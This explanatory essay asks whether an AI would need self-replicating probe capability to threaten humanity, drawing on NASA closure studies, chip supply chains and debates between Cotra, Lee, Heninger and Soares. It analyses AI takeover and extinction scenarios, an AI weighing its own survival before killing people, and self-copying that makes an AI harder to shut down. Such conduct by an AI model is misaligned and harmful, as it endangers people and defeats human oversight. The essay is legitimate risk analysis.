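# Must an AI be able to build self-replicating space probes before it can threaten humanity?

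## What the question asks, and what "threaten humanity" can mean

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another body, such as a moon or an asteroid, mines material there and builds complete copies of itself that go on to do the same. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Nobody has built one. Such a probe would have to run an entire industrial chain unaided, from ore to finished computer chip, and some people who doubt that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe use that chain as a test. They argue that an AI that cannot run it still needs miners, engineers and factory workers, so it cannot destroy humanity and survive. Others reply that an AI could kill a great many people, or take control away from them, with much less industrial ability.

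The two camps disagree about what machinery an AI would need to threaten humanity, and they often mean different things by "threaten humanity". The phrase can cover both a plague that kills a third of the world's population and a machine civilisation that outlives its makers, and an AI would need different equipment to bring about each.

### From a theory of automata to a spacecraft

The theory of self-replicating machines came well before the spacecraft. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the subject's early history as largely that of von Neumann's thinking in the 1940s and 1950s. He died in 1957 with most of that work unfinished or unpublished, and his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed many of the manuscripts.

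Von Neumann wanted to know how complicated a machine has to be before it can produce offspring at least as complicated as itself. A machine that builds from a plan must also give its offspring a plan, but a plan cannot contain a full copy of itself, any more than a box can hold another box of the same size. He solved this by dividing the machine into three parts: a description of the machine, a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, and a copier that duplicates a description without acting on it. The constructor builds a new constructor and a new copier. The copier then makes a second description and passes it to the new machine, which can reproduce in the same way.

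John von Neumann worked out the details of a self-copying machine on an imaginary grid of cells, each in one of 29 states. The machine's raw material is blank cells, so nothing has to be mined or smelted. The design shows that machines copying themselves is logically possible, but leaves open how hard it would be with real rock.

Others applied the idea of self-replicating machines to space. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle object to calling self-replicating machines of every design "von Neumann machines". They credit Calder in 1978 and Boyce and Davies in 1979 with informal speculation about self-replicating probes, and Freitas with the first quantitative engineering study. That study, *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), gave a preliminary sketch of a probe with a generation time of about a thousand years, assuming that human space and manufacturing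 technology would first improve roughly tenfold. The ship would deliver a "seed" factory of about 443 tons, which would spend 500 years making more factories. The resulting industrial complex would then build new probes, each with its own seed.

These writers were interested in how far probes could spread. Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that if any other intelligent species existed, its probes would have arrived here by now. *Chapter 6 More Recent Developments*, a survey of later work on self-reproducing machines, gives one reason he thought probes were a good investment. They need never go out of date, because their makers can radio them instructions for the latest devices after they arrive. Probes that cruise at a tenth of the speed of light could, by one estimate, fill a galaxy as large as ours in as little as about 500,000 years.

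### Why probes appear in writing on AI risk

Probes play much the same role when an AI sends them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) that was wholly indifferent to people would kill them, partly because living matter holds energy it could use. The extra energy might speed up its "intergalactic probes", letting it reach additional galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. He also gives a reason unrelated to space, which is that people who have built one superintelligence might build a second, and the first would prefer not to have a rival. The probes show how far the AI's activity could extend, but they aren't what kills people in either case.

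On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader complained that the arguments seemed to come mixed with a particular kind of utilitarianism and a taste for nanotechnology, von Neumann probes and Dyson spheres (structures that would enclose a star to collect its energy). The reader did not find these ideas convincing enough to justify people's confidence in them, and asked whether a minimal version of the argument could do without them. One participant replied that it could: "Humanity would be doomed, probes or no probes." This participant thought the probes mattered only as a reminder that any aliens living nearby would die too. Another said that anyone under about 50 might die of unaligned AI, that is, AI whose goals conflict with human ones, along with everyone they know.

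The exchange is good evidence that people who fear AI do not use the probe as a premise of their argument. It is a weak answer to the industrial sceptic, who can agree that the AI needs no spacecraft to kill people and still ask what would keep its computers running the following year.

### The claim as a conditional

Stated plainly, the disputed claim is this: if an AI cannot build a self-replicating probe, it cannot threaten humanity. That makes the ability to build a probe a necessary condition of the threat, meaning that there is no threat without it. A sufficient condition is one that is enough to guarantee the result. A shipyard that can build a submarine can certainly build something to cross a lake, so the skill of building submarines is sufficient for the crossing. It is not necessary, because a raft will do. In the same way, an AI that could turn an asteroid into copies of itself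 could almost certainly keep going without people, but it does not follow that an AI without this skill is harmless. (Nor would the skill be sufficient for a threat. The AI would also need some goal, order or malfunction that turned it against people.)

The conditional rests on four smaller claims:

1. An AI that cannot build a self-replicating probe cannot run the industry that makes chips, power equipment and robots.
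2. An AI that cannot run that industry depends on people.
3. An AI that depends on people cannot kill them all and survive.
4. An AI that cannot kill everyone and survive does not threaten humanity.

An AI's inability to build self-replicating space probes seems to be weak evidence that it could not run industry on Earth. A probe has to fly, and then make or carry everything it needs on a body with no power lines or suppliers. An AI on Earth would start with working mines, power stations and stocks of spare parts. It might learn to run all of these and still be unable to build a version that fits in a spacecraft. A sceptic would have a stronger argument in the AI's dependence on people, and that argument deserves serious consideration. The further inference from "cannot kill everyone and survive" to "does not threaten humanity" depends on what counts as a threat, so no discovery about mining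 or chipmaking could settle it.

At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, offered a definition that suits the better version. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. To qualify, the AIs must be able to "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. The definition covers what exists in the world as well as how clever the AI is. If an AI could run every power station through robots, but few of those robots existed and people still did the work, the population would not yet be self-sufficient.

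Cotra's milestone is demanding, because "indefinitely" means replacing whatever wears out, finding new materials when old sources fail, and eventually inventing technology beyond anything humans have. But it does not require a probe. Cotra expects that growth up to hard physical limits would involve colonising space, but if readers think this is impossible, she tells them to imagine growth that stops at the Earth's carrying capacity for AI "life".

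### Copying a program and building a computer

The word "replicate" is also ambiguous. Digital replication means that an AI copies its program onto other computers that already exist, which requires access, storage and electricity but no manufacturing. Physical replication means making the computers and the equipment that makes and powers them.

A self-reproducing machine can copy itself much faster in software than in metal. In 1995 two programmers published the first full implementation of a self-reproducing machine based on von Neumann's design, with a body of 6,329 cells and a string of instructions 145,315 cells long. A desktop computer can now run a complete copying cycle for a machine of this type in a few minutes. Freitas's probe, which would have to do the equivalent in metal, would need centuries even in theory.

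In Cotra's account, an AI might at first grow through software alone, by distilling itself into smaller models or making its code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Those gains would eventually run out. To grow further, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for them. An AI could therefore copy itself onto a million machines and still depend on human labour as much as before, so copying itself to another server does not refute the industrial sceptic. It may still matter a good deal for control, since an AI with many copies is harder to switch off, whether or not it could survive without people.

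### Five outcomes

At least five different things can go under the name of a threat to humanity:

1. A catastrophe that kills very many people but not everyone.
2. Takeover with humans alive, in which AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that humans can no longer reverse.
3. Extinction that also ends the AI, because nobody remains to maintain its machines.
4. Extinction that the AI survives.
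5. Expansion beyond Earth, in which AI systems spread to other planets or stars, with or without living humans behind them.

People who take AI takeover seriously do not treat takeover, mass death and extinction as one event. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, a participant whom others address as Paul put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at more like 50% than 99%. Another commenter gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these imply a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover. The same commenter later added that both mass death and extinction now seemed notably less likely. These figures are personal guesses, too rough to rely on, but the differences between them matter because they imply that most takeovers would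 leave somebody alive.

The probe requirement seems irrelevant to a catastrophe that stops short of extinction. It concerns what an AI could build for itself once people were gone, but in this case some people would survive and might keep running its data centres. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the standard argument to look for flaws in it, allows for destruction through "highly destructive ideas" that minds only mildly beyond our own might reach. Such an idea could need very little industry behind it. Paul goes further and suggests that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict. He finds this especially plausible for a weak AI, since a very powerful one could keep people from causing trouble with very little effort. If he is right, greater industrial strength might in this respect make mass killing less likely, which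 is the opposite of what the probe test assumes about capability and danger.

An AI that took over but left humans alive would not need to be able to build self-replicating probes, because people could still do the physical work. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Kings, too, ruled while depending on farmers. The standard argument that AI Impacts examines also includes a gradual route, in which AI systems come to control the future by accumulating power and resources. Whether an AI could hold such a position is an open question, but the answer depends on its leverage over people rather than its ability to refine silicon.

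The sceptical argument most often goes wrong over the case in which human extinction also ends the AI. Cotra writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out every last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". That is a strong reason for restraint in an AI that wants to continue and understands what it depends on. It would not restrain an AI that misjudged its position, placed no value on its own survival, or carried out the orders of a person who wanted everyone dead. The need for human labour therefore affects an AI's motive for killing everyone, but whether the means exist is a separate and difficult question.

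The industrial argument applies directly to an extinction that the AI survives, because something has to replace the human workforce. Cotra's definition describes what a lasting replacement would involve. But the AI would only need to be self-sufficient on Earth, and the ability to build a self-replicating probe would be far more than enough. Cotra says that AIs without enough robots might struggle to keep the power grid going if every human died at once, but adds that they might find a creative solution. An AI that could keep its machines running for some years on existing parts and stocks might not need the complete industry on the day the last person died, but it would need to be able to build that industry before the stocks ran out.

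Only expansion beyond Earth requires anything like a probe, and the probe doesn't always have to copy itself. An AI with a large industry on Earth could launch ordinary spacecraft one after another. Self-replication becomes important when the aim is to reach very many star systems without sending every ship from Earth. Expansion does not by itself determine what happens to people. Soares expects an indifferent AI to consume the Sun or the biosphere along the way, whereas Paul guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, a delay that even a slight preference for human survival might lead it to accept.

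## What machines need in order to copy themselves from raw material

How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on what it starts with. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of NASA's 1980 summer study, gives the example of a robot that reproduces, in a sense, by pushing the last fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete. The example shows how a generous supply of parts makes the problem trivial. The machine in von Neumann's first, informal model did more of the work. It sat in a "sea" of spare parts, picked them out one at a time, compared each with a tape of instructions and joined the ones it needed. A probe would have rock around it instead, and would have to make the parts before it could assemble anything.

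### From rock to machine

The NASA team worked through the production chain for a factory on the Moon, and Freitas and Zachary (1981) set out the same design in a shorter paper. In this design, a 100-tonne "seed" lands and unfolds over a year into a disc 120 metres across. It then produces 100 tonnes a year of the materials it is made of, either as goods for people or as more factory equipment.

The plan starts with prospecting. A spacecraft maps the landing site from orbit at a resolution of one metre, and robots on the ground then adjust the choice of site to account for anything the map missed. The designers had a large advantage because published measurements already gave the elemental composition of lunar soil.

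Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul the soil in. Later they fill the inner edge of the pit with the factory's slag, so that the factory can spread outwards over the filled ground.

The refining plant sorts the soil into minerals with an electric field and extracts the elements with hydrofluoric acid. It must also make the chemicals it uses. An acid-leaching unit of this kind scales down smoothly only to about a tonne, and many subsystems of the 100-tonne factory were already close to similar limits, so a much smaller seed would have needed a different design.

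A casting robot prepares moulds for parts, furnaces fill them with molten metal or basalt, and lasers finish the pieces that need close tolerances. Electronics need a separate production line. Other robots store the finished parts in a warehouse, assemble them, inspect the results and pass them to mobile robots for installation. The mobile robots also do repairs, so every breakdown takes parts and time away from growth.

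A canopy of solar cells a few metres above the ground powers the factory and grows with it. The team's estimates of the power needed ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The range is wide because the design is at a very early stage, and Freitas and Zachary call their own numbers "only crude estimates".

A central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, schedules all of this. By the team's count, a description of the whole factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. But nobody has produced a complete and tested set of instructions for such a factory.

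### Four kinds of closure

Closure is the share of a system's own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can produce without outside supply. Each of the four has its own test:

- Materials closure: the system can extract and process every material it consists of.
- Parts closure: if someone took all its machines to pieces, the system could make every piece.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do the work.
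- Information closure: it can direct and control every process by itself.

A system can have one kind and lack another. If people on Earth ran the lunar factory by remote control, it could still copy its hardware, but, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out, much of the information would come from outside. A very capable AI, by contrast, might be able to supply all the information a factory needs but own no factory. It also isn't enough for a system to make one of everything. The NASA team also asked whether it could make enough of each part, and fast enough.

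Parts closure may be impossible, because each machine the designer adds to fill a gap may contain parts that the factory cannot make, which would require further machines. Whether this ever stops depends on the average number of new parts, m, that the designer must add to make each part already on the list. The list grows forever if m is 1 or more, but a starting list of N parts levels off at N/(1 − m) if m is less than 1. A starting list of 1,000 parts would grow to 2,000 if m were 0.5, and to 10,000 if m were 0.9.

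The list of machines needed must be finite, because human industry already makes all of its own machines. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro reach the same conclusion in *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA engineering study from 1980. If someone dismantled every machine in existence, there would be a finite number of parts, many of them alike. A finite number of operations could make those parts, and a smaller number of machines could carry out those operations. The argument seems sound, but a finite list can still be enormous, and human industry has people working at every stage. The NASA summer team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" remained unknown. Knowing that size would show how much an AI must control before it could do without us.

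### How much rock a machine needs

The NASA team did calculate materials closure. For each element, they worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the plant recovers, which they took to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the lunar lowlands, so a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that is just 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine.

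The plant can extract one element after another from the same soil, so the amount of soil needed depends on whichever element is hardest to get. A factory built from only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, or 4,500 tonnes for a complete copy. A product with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product.

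In every case the team tried, the factory could get more than 90% of its materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Getting the last few per cent took between ten and a thousand times as much digging. A designer can either import the rare ingredients or redesign the machines to avoid them. Importing is cheaper if someone is available to send the ingredients.

### What the last four per cent costs

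Earlier work on space manufacturing suggested that a factory could supply 90 to 96% of its own needs, though those studies concerned factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts" because the factory needs them only in small amounts but cannot do without them. Freitas and Gilbreath list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely examples.

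Suppose that a 100-tonne factory has 96% closure. Each copy then needs 4 tonnes of parts from outside. If the number of factories doubles ten times, there will be 1,024 of them, of which 1,023 are new, and together the new ones will have needed

1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tonnes.

This would suit a space agency, which could ship 4,092 tonnes of parts and get 102,300 tonnes of factory. But without a supplier, the first copy would be missing 4 of its 100 tonnes, and if those included the controllers, the other 96 would stand idle. A stockpile would only delay the problem, because 100 tonnes of vitamin parts would be enough for only 25 copies.

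Even a steady supply allows only linear growth. If 40 tonnes arrive every year, the factories can make ten copies a year, whether there are ten of them or a thousand. The tenth doubling alone would need 2,048 tonnes. So partial closure removes the exponential growth that makes self-replication attractive, unless the supply can grow as fast as the factories.

The best-known numbers from the NASA study leave this limit out, because they assume that no factory ever lacks a part. By the study's calculations, if all the factories cooperate on each new one, the system's output would compound and could exceed a million tonnes a year after ten working years. After 18, it would approach 4 billion tonnes a year, roughly humanity's total industrial output at the time.

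### Why chips are the hardest part to close

Chips weigh almost nothing, so they hardly affect closure by mass. The equipment that makes them is the difficult part, because it has to produce extremely pure materials and place them in extremely fine patterns, and it contains lenses, sensors and chips of its own. A self-copying factory that makes its own chips would therefore also have to make this equipment and everything it requires. On Earth, a long chain of specialised suppliers does this work.

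In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a probe of under 100 kilograms, using existing or near-term technology, that would travel between asteroids and copy as much of itself as it could. A robotic arm would collect material. A 5-kilogram printer would lay down "metal clay", a metal powder in an organic binder, and heat would then burn off the binder and fuse the metal. Metallic asteroids would supply the powder, and carbon-rich ones would supply the binder. The arm would then assemble the finished pieces.

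Of the 70 kilograms in their mass budget, they count 47 as copied and 23 as brought from Earth. The copied share is therefore 67%, which they round to "roughly 70%". The probe makes its own structures, brackets, antennas and mechanical parts. Its makers must supply the computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells and optical components, along with the wiring and electrical parts inside the motors. The 47 kilograms seem to include all of the mining and printing equipment, even the wiring that the probe can't make, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

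Borgue and Hein's probe would not print its own electronics because the machines able to do it are complex and weigh more than 100 kilograms, which is more than the entire probe. To copy such a machine, the probe would need a much larger mining operation and much finer tools. Borgue and Hein also thought that the AI of 2020 was too weak to run a large self-copying industry. AI has improved a great deal since then, but better software does not reduce the weight of the machines needed to print electronics.

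Their probe stops copying itself when the supplied parts run out. They think it would still be worth building for missions that need more than about a dozen probes, because launching a box of electronics costs less than launching a dozen whole spacecraft.

*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) describes a more gradual plan, in which a lunar industry starts with partial closure and works up to full closure as it builds better tools. In its simple model, as little as 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about 20 years could grow to 156 tonnes, including 60 humanoid robots. People would run the machines remotely at first and hand over control later. This is more plausible than landing a complete industry in a single package, but it depends on two decades of deliveries and supervision from Earth.

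Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, prefers to design the machine around the available materials. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests that a probe could build nuclear reactors from lunar material, modelled on Magnox, an early British type that ran on unenriched uranium. He calls the dominance of solar cells in space "an accident of legacy" and points to an alternative, generators that use concentrated sunlight to drive electrons off a hot surface. His earlier design work replaces microchips with vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors, and relies on 3D printing to make electric motors. A vacuum tube needs metal, an insulator and a vacuum, and the Moon's surface is already in a vacuum.

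Vacuum tubes may well be the most promising way to let a factory with simple controllers make all its own parts, but they look much less promising for a factory run by a modern AI. The chips that run today's large models contain tens of billions of transistors each. At one gram per tube, 50 billion tubes would weigh 50,000 tonnes. This comparison is crude, because a circuit designed around tubes would not need one for every transistor, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for such a computer to fit into a probe. An AI might therefore be able to build a self-copying factory of this kind without being able to build a computer on which it could run.

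### What a complete interstellar probe adds

Freitas designed his probe for full closure, so it would make everything, including its fuel. Fully fuelled, the probe has a mass of 1.07 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 10.7 million tonnes. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) rounds this to 10¹⁰ kilograms. About 94% of the mass is fusion fuel, a mixture of helium-3 and deuterium that floating factories would extract from the atmosphere of a giant planet. The 443-tonne seed is about one part in 24,000 of the total mass.

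The ship is so large because it has to stop. Freitas started from Daedalus, a British design for a probe that would fly past a nearby star without slowing down. He doubled it to carry the seed and other equipment, then added an enormous extra stage so that the doubled Daedalus could be used to slow the ship down. Without fuel, the finished probe has a mass of about 560,000 tonnes, so the seed has to grow into an industry that can build something more than a thousand times heavier than the original seed.

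Freitas acknowledges that the design is rough, calling it a demonstration of plausibility and "not a set of blueprints". He scaled most components up from Daedalus, and he had no list of materials for more than half of the ship's mass excluding fuel. He estimated those materials from what American industry consumed between 1972 and 1976, with adjustments for a spacecraft. That was reasonable, but it means nobody has shown, part by part, that the seed could make the ship.

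Barlow also cautions that such a probe would be a collection of machines, not a single machine that divides like a giant bacterium. It would consist of robots that explore and gather resources, a slow assembler that refines materials and makes components, and a large factory built from those components. Only the robots and the assembler would travel, and the factory would be built at the destination.

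### What people have actually built

No publicly known machine has built a working copy of itself from ore. People have demonstrated individual steps in this process, usually with parts or feedstock that someone else had made.

The oldest demonstrations involve assembly. Decades ago, Lionel Penrose and others built simple devices that reproduce in specially prepared surroundings. Some later robots assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated modules, which is closer to von Neumann's sea of parts than to starting from raw material. Factories on Earth have gone further with human help. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant, announced by the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC in 1980, where robots would build other robots under about 100 human supervisors.

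Borgue and Hein list several partial successes, up to 2020, in technology for work in space. A machine aboard the International Space Station has printed plastic components since 2016. The company Planetary Resources printed an object from powdered meteorite. Researchers extracted water from icy soil by drilling into it in vacuum chambers on Earth. Japan's Hayabusa 2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft together collected well under a kilogram of material from asteroids, whereas the lunar factory would have to process 4,500 tonnes of soil for each copy.

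Ellery is among the most optimistic engineers in the field, and in 2025 he still described self-replication as a capability that people would soon have. Printing a bracket from meteorite powder is far from running all the steps together for years, at scale, with nobody there to clear a jam.

### Why a probe is a harder target than industry on Earth

A probe has to carry the industry it needs to copy itself. An interstellar probe would therefore need millions of tonnes of fuel and an engine that Barlow counts among the technologies we do not yet have. Even a small probe confined to the solar system has to keep every tool light, so Borgue and Hein gave up on having it make electronics. Industry on Earth does not have to be light or portable, so a chip factory can cover several football pitches if it needs to.

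The probe must also cope with ores that nobody has sampled. NASA's closure figures hold for one kind of lunar soil, and the team stressed that a fully closed factory must match its soil very closely. At another star, the probe would have to identify the local materials and adapt its chemistry to them. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, argue that a system trained in one range of environments does worse as its surroundings become less familiar, and eventually achieves almost nothing. They had the methods of 2018 in mind, and newer systems may adapt better, but they would still have to work out how to process unfamiliar ore, whereas a copper mine in Chile already has a process that suits its ore.

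A probe's electronics might also have to survive decades of radiation in open space, without the atmosphere and magnetic field that protect computers on Earth. Hein and Baxter describe protecting an AI from interstellar radiation as a neglected subject. They also estimate that a computer as powerful as a human brain would add dozens to hundreds of tonnes to a spacecraft launched in the 2050s.

The closure a machine needs also depends on how quickly it can be resupplied. A lunar factory can wait a few days for a box of bearings, so its designers can accept 96% closure. A probe at another star would wait decades for parts and years for an answer to a question sent home, so it needs full closure or a very large store of spares. An AI on Earth could make up a shortfall from existing stocks for a time.

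The Moon has some advantages over the Earth as a site for a self-replicating factory. It has a natural vacuum, and no people are nearby to interfere. The factory's designers can also start afresh with 18 elements, whereas existing industry uses more than 80. But an AI on Earth could choose the simpler designs too, and it would have air, water and rich ores. The NASA team described an industrial nation as a self-replicating "organism" made up of people and machines. They thought the machines could probably do without the people in the long run, but saw little economic reason to hurry, since the main advantage of a factory without workers is that it can operate in places where there are no people.

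On balance, a self-replicating probe is a harder target than a self-sufficient industry on Earth, though nobody can say how much harder.

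## The argument that an AI would die with the people who maintain it

An AI that never leaves the Earth doesn't need a probe, but it does need electricity and working chips, and at present people supply both. Fix (2023), an economist, asks what the AI eats for breakfast. He finds the idea of machines conquering the world terrifying but "wildly unrealistic". On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Nate Soares described AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people, never need to eat, and build their own infrastructure. The host, Nate Hagens, replied that they do need food, in the form of electricity. They may both be right, because Soares had in mind AIs that already build for themselves, while Hagens's reply applies to AIs that can't yet do so.

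The most careful version of the objection is Jeffrey Heninger's *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (AI Impacts, 2023), where TAI stands for "transformative artificial intelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had warned that losing to a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second". Heninger replied that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, he argued, the AI's power stations and chip factories would have no staff, and the AI would stop too.

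He argues that an AI needs power and chips, and that the equipment that provides them wears out. People repair and replace it, using skills that are hard to copy. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so he thinks it should not kill everyone until it can do this work itself. But it cannot be confident that it can do the work until it has tried, and people may notice it trying.

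### The power supply

People operate the power stations that supply data centres. Heninger points out that the grid also has many parts that can break, and that somebody has to make the replacements.

How long the power would last without people depends on its source. A coal plant would stop when it had burnt the coal within reach of its conveyors, or sooner if something jammed. A gas plant relies on compressors along the pipeline. Dams and solar farms need no fuel and could run for longer, but a grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment, and nobody would repair lines brought down by storms. Data centres have backup generators, usually with a few days' fuel at most. Nobody has tested this on a national grid, but most of it seems more likely to last for days or weeks than for years.

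Robots could in principle do the repairs. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, observed that few if any robots had the dexterity to mend overhead power lines, fix underground cables or replace failing servers. Manufacturers have since begun producing humanoid robots by the thousand. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly these robots will improve, but Cotra accepts that they are not very useful yet. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them properly.

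### The chip supply

An AI left without people would lose its chips more slowly than its power. Heninger says a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large AI models, lasts about five to seven years. The hardware could last longer, since that range may partly reflect when owners choose to buy something faster. Eventually it fails, though, and its replacement comes from what he calls one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step has only a few key firms, and the steps are in different parts of the world. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) similarly describes computing power as "profoundly monopolized" at key points in the chain.

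*The Silicon Leash*, by the blogger dnhkng, describes the best-known of these points, the machine that prints the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. Each machine fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and a laser hits every droplet twice to turn it into a plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors polished to within about an atom's height direct the light. ASML spent 17 years and over €6 billion developing the technology, and a machine now costs $180 million to $380 million.

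The factory around the machine is even harder to replace. By the same account, it costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. It uses millions of litres of ultrapure water a day and hundreds of speciality chemicals from dozens of countries. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a personal blog, but ASML's monopoly and the length of the supply chain are not in serious dispute.

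dnhkng concludes that even a superintelligent AI would depend on human cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years. That seems too confident, because an AI that only wanted to survive would not need the newest chips. Nvidia's A100, which ran many of the large models of the early 2020s, came from a production process that did not use EUV light at all. The older process still needs very advanced machines and very pure materials, but it doesn't depend on the single most difficult machine in the industry.

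The chip supply chain is also more flexible than a list of its weak points suggests, at least while people run it. Before 2022, Ukraine supplied roughly half the world's chip-grade neon. Chip production continued after Russia's invasion because manufacturers had stocks and found other sources. An AI without people would have to handle such disruptions itself, and would need machines to produce the neon.

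### How fast a stock of chips would shrink

Suppose that an AI has a million chips with a mean life of six years, the middle of Heninger's range, and that nobody makes any more. Suppose too that a working chip is equally likely to fail in any given month, however old it is. The share still working after t years is then

e^(−t/6)

which gives:

| Years without new chips | Share still working | Chips left from a million |
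|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 846,000 |
| 3 | 61% | 607,000 |
| 6 | 37% | 368,000 |
| 12 | 14% | 135,000 |
| 20 | 3.6% | 36,000 |

Of a million chips, half would fail in a little over four years, but tens of thousands would still work after twenty. To keep a million running, the AI would need about 167,000 new chips a year.

A constant failure rate probably overstates how many chips would survive the longer periods, because a chip that has run for 15 years is more likely to fail than a new one. The example may be too pessimistic in other ways, because an AI could run its chips more slowly and at lower temperatures, or leave some switched off until it needed them.

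The surviving chips would also have to be in usable machines. AI servers often hold eight GPUs, and with these numbers, the chance that all eight still work after a year is only about 26%. Software can route work around some of the dead chips, but replacing them means opening the servers and moving parts between them.

The power might well fail before many chips wore out. If the electricity stopped after one month, almost 99% of the chips would still work, though none would be running. But an AI that could keep a few power sources going and salvage parts might have years to learn everything else it needed to know.

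### Skills that nobody has written down

Whether those years would be enough depends largely on tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced workers have not written down in a form others can follow. Heninger says much of the chip industry's knowledge is tacit. Engineers pick it up through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. He adds that robots with hands as good as ours would not solve the problem, because most people have such hands and still need to learn each skill.

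dnhkng offers a comparison between the two chipmakers TSMC, in Taiwan, and Samsung, in South Korea. Both buy machines from ASML and have research budgets of similar size. Yet at the "5-nanometre" generation, TSMC's yield (the share of its chips that work) was 80 to 90% or more, while Samsung struggled to reach 50%. At 3 nanometres the gap was about as large. The blogger attributes this to decades of unrecorded experience, such as a shift that knows one tool runs slightly hot and adjusts for it.

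The comparison is only weak evidence. The companies do not routinely publish their yields, so the figures are mostly outside estimates. The two also used different transistor designs at 3 nanometres, so they were not doing the same job with the same equipment. The blog's other example is the 12 to 18 months of hands-on training that TSMC gives American engineers in Taiwan before they work at its Arizona factory. That is a long time, but it also shows that willing teachers can pass on the skills in less than two years.

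In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

This is only a thought experiment, and "decades" is a guess. It also understates the difficulty an AI would face if everyone died, because it leaves the rest of humanity with power, transport, chemical suppliers and several billion people who can work. With everyone dead, all the industries that supply the chip factories would lose their workers at once.

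Cotra first replies that by then companies would have trained AI systems on the tacit knowledge, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because it is profitable to automate what the Taiwanese worker does. Lee isn't sure it is profitable. He expects factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and people remain because machines sometimes need fixing. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so there will be heavy pressure to expand. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that the shortage of hard-to-transfer expertise may be what limits expansion. If so, companies would have a strong incentive to capture tacit knowledge but would find it hard to do.

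The interviewer, Clara Collier, raises a difficulty that seems at least as serious. A company may well pay to automate a chip factory, but the supply chain also includes thousands of components made further upstream, and the reward for automating any one of them is smaller. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would take over most of these tasks together, much as language models learnt coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. That is possible, but her first reply then depends on robots that nobody has yet built.

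Her second reply is that AIs might become very good at learning unfamiliar tasks. They could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* went further, and thought a future AI could probably recover any human knowledge if it could sense and handle things at least as well as people do. In the long run this seems right, since the first engineers had nobody to teach them either. But learning this way would be slow. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory, so an AI could run many experiments at once but only a few in sequence each year.

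The attrition example roughly shows how much the speed of learning matters. An AI that restarted chip production within two years would still have about 72% of its original chips. If it took twenty years, it would have 3.6%, and would probably have lost its power long before then.

### Why an AI would have trouble testing its replacement industry

An AI could assume that its skills were good enough, but Heninger calls this gambling its future on skills it has never tested. Even if the AI were very confident in each skill, there could still be a good deal of doubt about whether it would survive. As a made-up example, suppose that survival depends on 1,000 independent tasks, and that the AI is 99.9% sure it can do each one. The chance that it can do all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A failure would not always be fatal, since the AI might have time to correct it.

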